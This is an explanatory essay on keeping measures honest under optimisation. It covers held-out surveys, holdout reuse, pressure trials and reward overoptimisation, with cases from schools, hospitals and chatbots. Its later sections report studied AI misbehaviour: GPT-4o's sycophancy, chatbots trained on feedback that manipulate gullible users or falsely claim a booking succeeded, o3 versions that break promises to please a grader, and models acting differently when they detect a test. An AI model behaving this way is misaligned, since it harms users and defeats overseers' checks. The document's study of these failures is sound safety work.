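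The model assumes that the nurse cares about planning for its own sake. An AI system in training may have no such motive, and any behaviour the reward omits survives only as a habit from earlier training. Developers often penalise a system for drifting too far from its starting point, which helps preserve those habits but doesn't correct errors in the reward.

The hospital would therefore learn more from adding readmissions as its next indicator than from adding a second question about courtesy, even though readmissions are a much noisier measure. The second question would be easy to add and would make the existing score more precise, but it would not bring the nurse back to planning.

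## Keep some results out of training and routine decisions

If the hospital starts paying the nurse for fewer readmissions, readmissions become a target too. Managers could lower the figure by helping patients prepare for home, or by treating returning patients in a day unit, where they don't count as admitted. People can game any indicator in the score, so the survey body needs at least one held-out measure. Somebody collects this measure to check the ones in use, but keeps it out of training and routine decisions.

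A city might, for example, fund its programmes according to an annual life satisfaction survey. Every second year, an independent body could ask a different sample of residents about their sleep, friendships and worries, with no budget depending on the answers. If life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points over four years and the results of the second survey don't improve, the city has a reason to find out why before it spends more on whatever raised the score.

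### Why one survey can't do both jobs

Schools have the longest experience with this problem. Education officials often use one set of tests both to track what pupils know and to reward teachers. The economist Derek Neal argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013) that the features that make a test good for tracking pupils' knowledge make it bad for rewarding teachers.

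To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test developers have to know how hard the questions are. Otherwise, a higher average could mean either better pupils or easier questions. Developers therefore reuse some questions or try out new ones on pupils beforehand. In many systems, at least 20% of the questions come from the previous year's test, and a standard handbook recommends making the repeated questions a miniature version of the whole test. Developers also favour question formats that have given consistent results before. These practices do no harm when teachers have nothing to gain from higher scores, but when their pay depends on the scores, they can use old tests to coach pupils for the next one.

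Neal gives the example of the American exam for accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011 the examiners changed the section's computer format but made no significant change to its content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. Accounting courses are unlikely to have improved for five years and then suddenly worsened. Neal thinks coaching companies had gradually mastered the old format and had to start again with the new one.

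He proposes two separate systems. The tracking test keeps its familiar questions, and nobody gains or loses by the results. The test that determines rewards uses new questions in unpredictable formats every year. Officials can't compare its scores between years, but they can rank schools against others with similar pupils, which is enough to decide who gets a bonus. The ranks can't show whether all schools are getting worse, so the tracking test is still needed.

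The same conflict arises in well-being surveys. The OECD recommends standard wording to keep results comparable, but that wording is public. A ministry could follow Neal by rewarding regions for their rank on questions that change every year, while a statistical office keeps asking the standard question for information only.

Changing the questions is a weaker defence in a survey than in an exam. A pupil who has memorised last year's answers can't use them on new questions, but a patient whose nurse has begged for top marks can give them on any scale. New wording helps against tricks that depend on the old wording, such as a chatbot learning to call its own advice "helpful" just before a question about helpfulness. It does little against pressure or general flattery, so the held-out survey should also reach people at a time and place the optimiser doesn't control.

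### What a national test revealed about Texas

During the 1990s, scores on Texas's state test, the TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils in Texas also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which affected nobody's career. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the two tests in standard deviations, which put them on a common scale.

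| | State test (TAAS) | National test (NAEP) |
|---|---|---|
| What depended on it | Pupils' graduation, teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay | Nothing |
| Who gave it | The pupils' own teachers | Trained administrators |
| Questions | Published after each test, and very similar the next year | Each pupil answers a sample from a larger set |
| Gain in reading among fourth graders, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
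| Reading gap between white and black fourth graders, 1998 | About half the NAEP gap, after shrinking for four years | One standard deviation, after widening slightly |

On the national test, fourth graders' reading scores rose slightly in Texas, but they also rose in the rest of the country. The gains on the state test were two to three times as large. The state test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up quickly, which the national test did not. An official who had only the state test would have concluded that the reforms were closing the gap.

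Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, pupils in Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on the national test, well above the national trend, although their gains on the state test were even larger. A held-out measure can therefore provide evidence that a programme worked, as well as evidence that its results were inflated.

Klein and colleagues didn't establish why the two tests diverged. They consider it plausible that schools spent much class time on narrow preparation for the state test, and that schools with many poor and minority pupils did so most. The tests also cover somewhat different material, so a smaller gain on the national test doesn't prove that the rest of the state gain was fake. Texas was also excluding more pupils with disabilities from the national test, which may have made even the modest gains there look too large.

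A second part of the study was weaker. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 schools and found that a school's average on the state test had almost no relationship with its average on the others. Lorence replied in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* with data on all eligible pupils in the state, which showed that TAAS scores correlated moderately to highly with scores on another standard test. That is a good reason to distrust the result from the 20 schools, which Klein and colleagues had hesitated to generalise. But Lorence's finding doesn't explain the gap in gains, because coaching that added 0.3 to every school's average would leave the correlation between the tests unchanged.

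The national test, NAEP, was a useful check partly because it ran only every few years in each subject and gave no results for individual schools, so nobody could reward a school for its score. A designer can copy this by making the held-out sample large enough to judge the whole programme but too small to rank the clinics or offices within it.

### New people or new questions

A held-out survey can put the old questions to new people, or it can use new questions. These two kinds of independence catch different errors, a point Wahi (2026) makes about AI systems graded by other AI systems in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In one case, revised instructions raised the share of answers whose reasoning an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had adopted wording that the judge tended to approve, but the system had become no more precise at finding defects.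 Testing it on new cases with the same judge would have confirmed the false improvement.

| Held-out survey | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, new people | Luck, and special treatment of the people in the main survey | Flattery that works on everyone |
| New questions, same people | Coaching on the old wording | Special treatment of those people |
| Different evidence, new people | Both of these | Errors that affect both kinds of evidence |

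The cheapest held-out survey repeats the usual question with a fresh sample. It is worth having, but it proves much less than people tend to assume.

### How held-out results leak back

A measure can influence an optimiser even if no model trains on it and no budget depends on it, because people use the results to choose between versions. Wahi lists several ways this can happen, including through the choice of which stage of a training run to keep, the decision about when to stop, and analysts' repeated judgements about what to try next.

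Picking the chatbot version with the highest survey average can make it look better than it is, even if no version was trained on the survey. Suppose a developer surveys 1,600 users of each of 20 versions that are equally good for users. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, each average has a standard error of 2/√1,600 = 0.05 points. The highest of 20 such averages is typically about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks 1.87 × 0.05, or about 0.09 points, better than it is.

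If the developer then surveys 1,600 new users of the winning version, the expected gain is zero, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over to new people. The developer has to report the new figure alone, because averaging it with the old one would bring back half of the gain that came from luck.

Choosing the highest-scoring version still makes sense when the versions really differ, because part of its lead is then real, and a fresh sample shows roughly how much.

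A fresh sample loses its value if the team can keep drawing new ones until a version passes. Suppose the team releases the first version that scores at least 0.05 points above the true average in a fresh survey. A version that is no better than the others has a 16% chance of passing. If the team tests up to five such versions, the chance that one passes is 58%. The error comes from stopping at the first pass, even though each survey is properly random. The survey body can prevent this by counting the attempts and publishing all of them.

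Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between two anonymous responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The paper recommends a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time per company. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their statistical point doesn't depend on who makes it, because the best of 27 scores is too high for the same reason as the best of 20.

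The votes were also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the leaderboard's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company that tests more versions also collects more of these data, so private testing can help it train models as well as choose between them.

*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that do machine-learning research, which separates these uses. Before the search begins, the system divides the available data at random. The agents see 80%, another 10% guides the search, and the last 10% is used to choose the final result. A separate program computes the scores out of the agents' reach, so the agents never report their own. A chatbot developer could divide its users in the same way and add a group whose answers nobody looks at until after the final choice.

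Planted cases can reveal some leaks. Wahi describes test questions whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so a system that gives that answer has probably seen the answer key. A survey body could put a few of its own staff on the list for the held-out survey. If a clinic then sends them a friendly letter that other patients don't get, the list has leaked.

### A holdout with a budget

A measure is useless if nobody ever acts on it, but every action reveals some information about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit how much is revealed.

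They first showed how quickly an ordinary holdout becomes unreliable with repeated use. They generated 10,000 records for building a predictor and another 10,000 as a holdout for checking it. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label with two equally likely values, so no predictor could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the first set, kept those that the holdout confirmed, and combined 500 of them. The resulting predictor scored over 63% on both sets but only about 50% on new data. Although the analyst had used the holdout only to confirm attributes found in the first set, the 500 attributes had passed that check by chance, and combining them inflated the holdout score.

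Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For a well-being survey, it would work like this:

1. The developer surveys one random group of users and the survey body surveys another, with the same question.
2. The developer submits a version's result from its own group.
3. The algorithm compares the two averages. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the developer's own figure, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
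4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, which this example leaves out. The threshold is 0.1 points and the budget starts at five.

| Version | Developer's survey | Held-out survey | What the developer learns | Budget left |
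|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.12 | 5 |
| B | +0.25 | +0.02 | About +0.02, plus noise | 4 |
| C | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.08 | 4 |

Checks that find agreement use almost none of the budget. A careful developer whose results usually hold up can therefore ask a very large number of questions, while one who keeps pursuing chance results soon uses up the budget. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm's reports were off by at most about 4 percentage points, the threshold Dwork and colleagues had set.

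Taken literally, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out respondents per unit of budget to guarantee accuracy to within one point on a 0 to 10 scale, with 95% confidence, for 100 questions. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's values for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 records and looser settings. Even so, the method needs enough respondents that it suits a large chatbot company better than a hospital.

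A simpler result in the same paper gives smaller organisations a rule of thumb. If the survey body has already given k yes-or-no answers from the same held-out sample, the chance that the next answer misleads is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with a fresh sample. Suppose a check on a fresh sample approves a bad programme once in 1,000 times. After five answers the risk could be as high as 3.2%, and after ten the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The true risk is usually much lower, but a clinic that can afford only one held-out sample should plan to use it only a few times and ask for a pass or fail instead of a full report.

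Neither method helps with flattery, which inflates both surveys equally, so the algorithm will report that they agree.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a launch in which the checks missed the same flaw that the reward missed. Besides the users' clicks, the update included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined model then went through several kinds of review.

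| Check before launch | Result | Could it detect flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good | No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the model | Hardly, since it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Partly, although nobody named sycophancy as the problem |

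The trial with users counted the same kind of clicks that had just entered the training reward, so it was not an independent check. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers' impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to a held-out measure. Their doubts were vague and mostly about tone and style, so they would have been easy to dismiss even without good numbers to weigh against them.

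OpenAI launched the update despite those doubts because users had responded well. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch the wrong call. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the trial numbers look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. The first promise matters most for a held-out measure. OpenAI had the warning before the launch, but no rule for what to do if it conflicted with the click data. A survey body should set such a rule in advance, for instance by requiring a delay and a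 written explanation whenever the held-out measure falls while the main score rises.

One launch, described by the company responsible, can't show how often expert testers are right, since they may also raise vague doubts about many updates that turn out well. The new sycophancy tests will also become less informative. Once every release has to pass them, teams will choose versions that pass, and OpenAI will need other evidence that those versions flatter people less.

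### Should later answers train the model?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Researchers disagree more about how to use people's answers about long-term satisfaction than about whether to collect them.

Anderson and colleagues want an opt-in chatbot mode for long-term well-being. They would survey willing users days or weeks after a conversation and use the answers first to evaluate models and then, "where validated", to train them. The paper's conference abstract proposes "incorporating longitudinal metrics into training" without that condition.

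They describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's side. The second comes from a model trained to predict how a conversation will turn out from only part of it. The third compares whole conversations by their later results and ranks those that lead to less regret higher.

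Anderson and colleagues mainly argue that a developer has to train on something. If long-term outcomes stay out of the reward, the developer will train on whatever signal is plentiful, usually approval and continued use. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a silent date is still interested will keep hearing that the date is probably just busy. Each reply is pleasant and perhaps reasonable, but a few weeks of them can stop the person from accepting that the date has lost interest. Training on ratings of single replies never penalises this cumulative effect. They accept that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but point out that engagement also shapes people's lives and that nobody audits its effect.

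The argument against training on follow-up surveys is that it removes the last independent check. Suppose a companion chatbot's developer asks users about loneliness after six weeks and rewards the model when reported loneliness falls. The model may learn to help users have fewer lonely evenings, or to persuade them that evenings alone are nothing to worry about. Reported loneliness falls either way. A follow-up kept out of training could expose a chatbot that only pleased people in the moment. Once the follow-up is part of the training target, the developer can't tell the two outcomes apart without another late measure.

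A study can show that follow-up answers agree with other signs of well-being before any model is trained to raise them, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the agreement may not survive training. A stronger validation would train a model to raise follow-up scores in a small trial and check whether the agreement holds.

Anderson and colleagues are right that keeping follow-up answers out of training has a drawback. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did far worse for shoppers than the one trained with hindsight. A developer that refuses to train on later answers preserves them as a check but keeps training on the worse target, so it may continue to cause harm that its follow-ups accurately record.

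It is better to use a follow-up in training only when another measure is ready to replace it as the check. The replacement should have different sources of error, as reports from friends or health records do, and the developer should start collecting it at least one full follow-up period earlier so that there is a baseline from before the change. It is also worth keeping the follow-ups of a random tenth of users out of training permanently, to show whether the model has merely fitted the other nine-tenths. This group can't replace the second measure, because a model that has learned to talk people out of feeling lonely will do so with them too.

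The supply of good replacement measures is limited. Measures of well-being share many of their errors, so each replacement is likely to be less independent than the one before. A developer should therefore promote a measure into training or routine decisions rarely, and only for a large expected benefit. Training on a surrogate index instead of the real answers makes the check last longer, although every correction to the index weakens the check slightly.

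### Secret, rotating and random measures

An optimiser can't easily aim at a measure that is hidden from it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument in 1830 about civil service exams, where candidates who can't predict the questions have to study everything. Two British researchers proposed something similar for the National Health Service in 2004, after hospitals had learned to game its published targets.

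In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) examined when such uncertainty helps an employer. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but his employer doesn't. If the employer announces the rewards, the worker concentrates too much on the easy task. The employer can instead publish two pay formulas that favour different tasks, choose one at random, and reveal the choice only after the work is done.

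Suppose a care-home manager has ten spare hours a week. An hour spent on music raises residents' mood score by 2 points, and an hour spent on care planning raises their health score by 1.

| Pay rule | All ten hours on music | Hours split to raise both scores equally |
|---|---|---|
| £50 a point on both measures | £1,000 | £667 |
| £100 a point on one measure, chosen by coin toss | £2,000 or nothing | £667 whichever measure the coin picks |

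Under the first rule, the manager spends all ten hours on music. Under the second, a manager who does this still earns £1,000 on average, but earns nothing half the time. A cautious manager will move some hours into planning, accepting lower expected pay in return for less risk, and a very cautious one will split the hours almost equally.

A secret formula exposes the worker to risk he dislikes, so the employer has to pay more to keep him. Ederer and colleagues prove that a public formula is better unless three conditions hold: the worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, he is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer gains enough from balanced effort. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, because a little risk is then enough to make him balance them.

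The second condition usually isn't met when an AI system is being trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, regardless of how much the reward varies. If a developer tosses a coin before each training step to decide whether mood or health counts, the model learns, on average, what it would have learned from a reward that weights the two equally. Choosing the measure at random therefore won't discourage the model from gaming it, though it may still discourage the managers of an AI company, whose bonuses are at stake.

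Keeping a measure secret is also difficult. Neal considers it practically impossible when the stakes are high, because people can reconstruct the rules from old tests. Respondents can reveal the questions too, so a hospital can learn what is on a confidential survey by asking a few patients who took it.

Secrecy also weakens accountability, and the people running the survey may gain the most from keeping results hidden. A clinic that loses money because of a hidden measure can't check the calculation or argue that the question was unfair. Citizens can't tell whether a ministry chose the measure before or after it saw the results, and Frey and Gallus list adopting a new index to replace a bad number as a form of manipulation.

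| Arrangement | What it protects against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secret measure | Coaching aimed at a known question | Outsiders can't check it, and it leaks |
| New questions every year | Coaching based on old questionnaires | Results from different years aren't comparable |
| Random draw from a public list | Concentrating on one item on the list | Pay becomes riskier, and anything off the list still counts for nothing |

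A random draw from a public list is the easiest of the three to defend. The survey body publishes perhaps 30 questions that cover the main parts of well-being and announces when it will draw five of them. Everyone knows which questions may count, and an outside observer can watch the draw. The survey body publishes the five questions and the results after the survey. It also asks a few fixed questions every year that don't affect anyone's pay, so that results can be compared over time.

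Held-out measures need somewhat more secrecy than this, but only for a while. Before the programme starts, the survey body can deposit the questions and the planned analysis with an auditor or a court, so that it can't change them after seeing the answers and the optimiser can't prepare for them. When it publishes the results, it should publish the questions too, even though that makes the questions less useful next time.

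## Test whether the score still tracks well-being under pressure

A held-out measure can show that a score no longer tracks well-being, but often only after thousands of people have been affected. A pressure trial is designed to find the point where the score stops tracking well-being, using a small group. An optimiser tries hard to raise the scores of consenting, closely monitored volunteers, while the survey body measures their well-being by a more expensive method and plots the results against the scores.

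### What a trial looks like

Suppose a developer wants to train a companion chatbot on its users' weekly satisfaction ratings. The developer prepares five versions, trained on those ratings for zero, one, two, four and eight rounds. The survey body randomly assigns volunteers to the versions. After eight weeks, it interviews each volunteer at length, talks to their friends and collects their sleep records, which would be far too expensive for every user. These invented results are changes from the untrained version, in standard deviations.

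| Rounds of training | Satisfaction rating | Costlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 8 | +1.1 | −0.1 |

The ratings alone would lead the developer to release the version with eight rounds. But a graph of the costlier well-being measure against the ratings rises, flattens and then falls. The first round raised well-being by 0.2 and the rating by 0.3. Going from two rounds to four raised the rating by another 0.3 but lowered well-being by 0.1, so the developer should stop at two.

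A hospital group could run the same trial by giving randomly chosen wards bonuses of different sizes. Staff may need months to discover what raises the score, so a short trial would make the score look harder to game than it is. To address this, the group could pay a separate team to raise the score on a few wards by any legal means, since that team would look for tricks from the first day.

### The overoptimisation curves

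Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured curves of this shape for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these as the proxy.

The simplest way to push on a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The starting model writes n responses, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how far the selected responses have moved from what the starting model would usually write. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward follows

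true reward = d(a − bd),

where a is how fast the reward rises at first and b is how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1:

| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
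| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so the last two rows only illustrate the algebra. If b is 0.25, the peak comes much sooner, at d = 2, or about 150 responses, and a third of the gain is lost by 60,000 responses. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b, and proxies trained on more data gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

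For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(a − b log d). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Normally distributed random error, which made the ministry's 2-point lead worth only 1, can slow the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal failures, in which optimised responses become unlike anything the proxy was trained on. In a pressure trial, a costlier measure can be expected to rise more slowly than the score because of random error. If it falls while the score rises, such error is not a sufficient explanation.

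### Later work on the curves

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model for a chatbot to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. As a stand-in for the true reward, it used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of such training, did not eliminate the problem.

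How far a developer can push also depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simple model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how widely responses vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more pressure only risks overoptimisation. If p is 0.01, a hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 10,000 to a million, raises the limit on the gain by only about 37%.

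Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Their true reward was again a model's score, and the errors in their comparisons were random noise around it. The errors caused by flattery aren't random, so even a million ratings from flattered users don't justify a developer optimizing harder for the score.

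### What carries over to surveys of people

The values of a and b are specific to particular reward models, so a designer can't look them up for a life satisfaction question, and KL divergence has no obvious meaning for a ministry or a hospital ward. The true reward also came from a fixed model, whereas people answering a survey can get tired, lower their expectations or grow fond of a chatbot. Gao and colleagues add that their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

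The shape is still a useful guide to what a trial should look for. The proxy score kept climbing after the true reward had started to fall, so the score alone could not have shown where the true reward peaked. The peak also shifted with the quality of the proxy and the method of optimisation, so the survey body has to find it again for each new questionnaire or training method.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues came closest to a pressure trial with real people. It used five versions of a chatbot, set at points on a scale from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). A preliminary study with 297 people had confirmed that higher settings made the chatbot seem steadily more sociable without making it less coherent.

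People liked the version at +0.5 best, and the one at +1 less. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at +0.5. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a version set to about +0.28, and models had been becoming more relationship-seeking since 2023. A developer who kept adjusting a model to raise its ratings would therefore end up close to the setting that created the most attachment, with no benefit to users' health.

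Kirk and colleagues increased one trait by hand, whereas an optimiser searches for anything that raises the rating, including behaviour that nobody thought to vary. A full pressure trial therefore has to train on the score itself and include a comparison group that uses an unchanged version for the same length of time. In Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days, and several changes in how they interacted with it came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Without a non-personalised comparison group, the researchers could have attributed those changes to personalisation.

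### A small group that the average hides

A chatbot can learn to treat a few users badly while giving everyone else good advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent, rewarded encouragement to give in.

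Even when only 2% of users belonged to that minority, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still advising the rest properly. Two users could describe nearly the same problem and get opposite answers because of a line about their character. This also happened when the descriptions distinguished users by details other than gullibility.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice.

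Another remedy replaced the harm with one that was harder to see. In a booking task, the chatbot had learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that training can find a small susceptible group, but they don't show how many such users a real chatbot has or how those users would rate it. Still, a survey body can't rule out the problem by looking at averages. Suppose a new version improves life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 98% of users and lowers it by 2 points for the rest. The average rises by 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 2, or about 0.06 points, so the version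 looks like a modest success.

A trial of 500 people would include about ten from the harmed group, too few to detect even a 2-point drop reliably. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a drop that size takes 16 people from the group in each arm, which means 800 randomly chosen participants per arm. A half-point drop would take 12,800 per arm. Recruiting extra people from at-risk groups is much cheaper, if the survey body can guess which groups those are.

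*Who's in Charge?* found that about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. The potential was also higher when users showed signs of vulnerability, attachment or dependence. A survey body could therefore measure loneliness and reliance on AI before the trial and report results separately for people who score high on either.

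To catch harm to groups nobody thought to check, the test can count how many people got much worse. If 3% of the comparison group drop by 2 points or more for ordinary reasons, but 5% of people using the new version drop that much, something has gone wrong for about one user in fifty. Detecting that difference takes roughly 1,500 people in each arm.

### When the model can tell which survey counts

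A pressure trial relies on the chatbot behaving the same way during the trial as it will afterwards. It may not if it has learned to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

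A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents claiming that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
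3. They gave both copies the same task, with no mention of either preference, and compared what they did.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its work without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
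| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about its grader. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports. On neutral coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tasks.

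This was one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and none of the versions was the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get the method working, so finding no effect in another model might only mean that the fake documents failed to persuade it.

A chatbot might detect, from its instructions or from the way volunteers write, that it is in a trial that ends with long interviews. It may then give careful, honest advice during the trial, which would produce good interview results, and go back to flattery after release, when only the weekly rating counts. Keeping survey results out of training doesn't prevent this if the model can already identify which conversations the survey covers.

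The developer should therefore make trial conversations look like any others and keep all mention of the trial out of the model's instructions. It could also adapt the method to surveys by training one copy of the model to believe that the weekly rating determines its reward and another to believe that a six-month follow-up does. If the first copy flatters lonely users and the second doesn't, the model's good behaviour depends on which survey it believes determines its reward. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such set-ups as tests and choose the answer they expect to look best, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

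### Setting a threshold for divergence

Meta learned from a failed update how far it could optimize a proxy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reward models scored version 12's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

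The company then treated a wide gap between the two figures as a warning and decided to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%. Engagement rose again with the next three versions. Nie and colleagues take this as support for the limit, but they set it after the failure, based on a handful of releases, and other changes could explain the recovery. They were also aiming for engagement, so a version that passed could still have been bad for people. A well-being trial can also treat scores above a limit as suspect, but it has to set that limit using its own, more expensive measure.

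### A working protocol

1. **Take a baseline.** Measure both the score and the costlier measure before the trial, for everyone, and assign a random group to the unchanged version or the old pay rule.
2. **Name the subgroups.** List them before any results arrive, recruit enough people in each, and decide how large a personal decline counts as serious.
3. **Raise the pressure in steps.** Start with the weakest version and wait for the costlier results before moving on, even though this is slower than testing all versions at once.
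4. **Set a divergence threshold.** One possible rule is that the costlier measure must gain at least a third as much as the score at each step. In the companion example, the moves to one and two rounds pass, and the move to four fails.
5. **Fix the stopping rule.** Write down which results end the trial, for instance a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in any named subgroup or a single serious injury linked to the product. Give the decision to someone who gains nothing from a launch.
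6. **Repeat the trial after every change** to the questions, the reward, the model or the people it serves.

The thresholds must allow for noise. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per version, while 180 are enough for 0.3. A small trial can detect a serious decline but can't locate the peak precisely, so a developer with only a small trial should stop well short of the apparent peak.

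Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If nothing is wrong and the survey body checks the results five times, using the usual 5% test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. That is acceptable if an alarm only pauses the trial until a fresh sample confirms or refutes it.

Repeating the trial is the step companies will most want to skip, because most changes seem minor. Each part of the flattering GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI concluded afterward that no launch is small. The trial should use the combined version that people will get.

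### Ethical limits

A pressure trial deliberately exposes people to something that may make them worse off. Consent is harder to obtain than in most surveys, because volunteers who know which trick to expect may no longer be influenced by it. The survey body can tell volunteers that some versions may flatter them or encourage dependence, without revealing who has which version, and explain everything afterwards.

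Kirk and colleagues had ethical approval and gave participants weekly debriefings, advice at the end, and a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants used the button only for technical problems, yet 23% of them came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. Sadness about losing the chatbot rose most in the last week, so the end of a trial needs as much care as the beginning.

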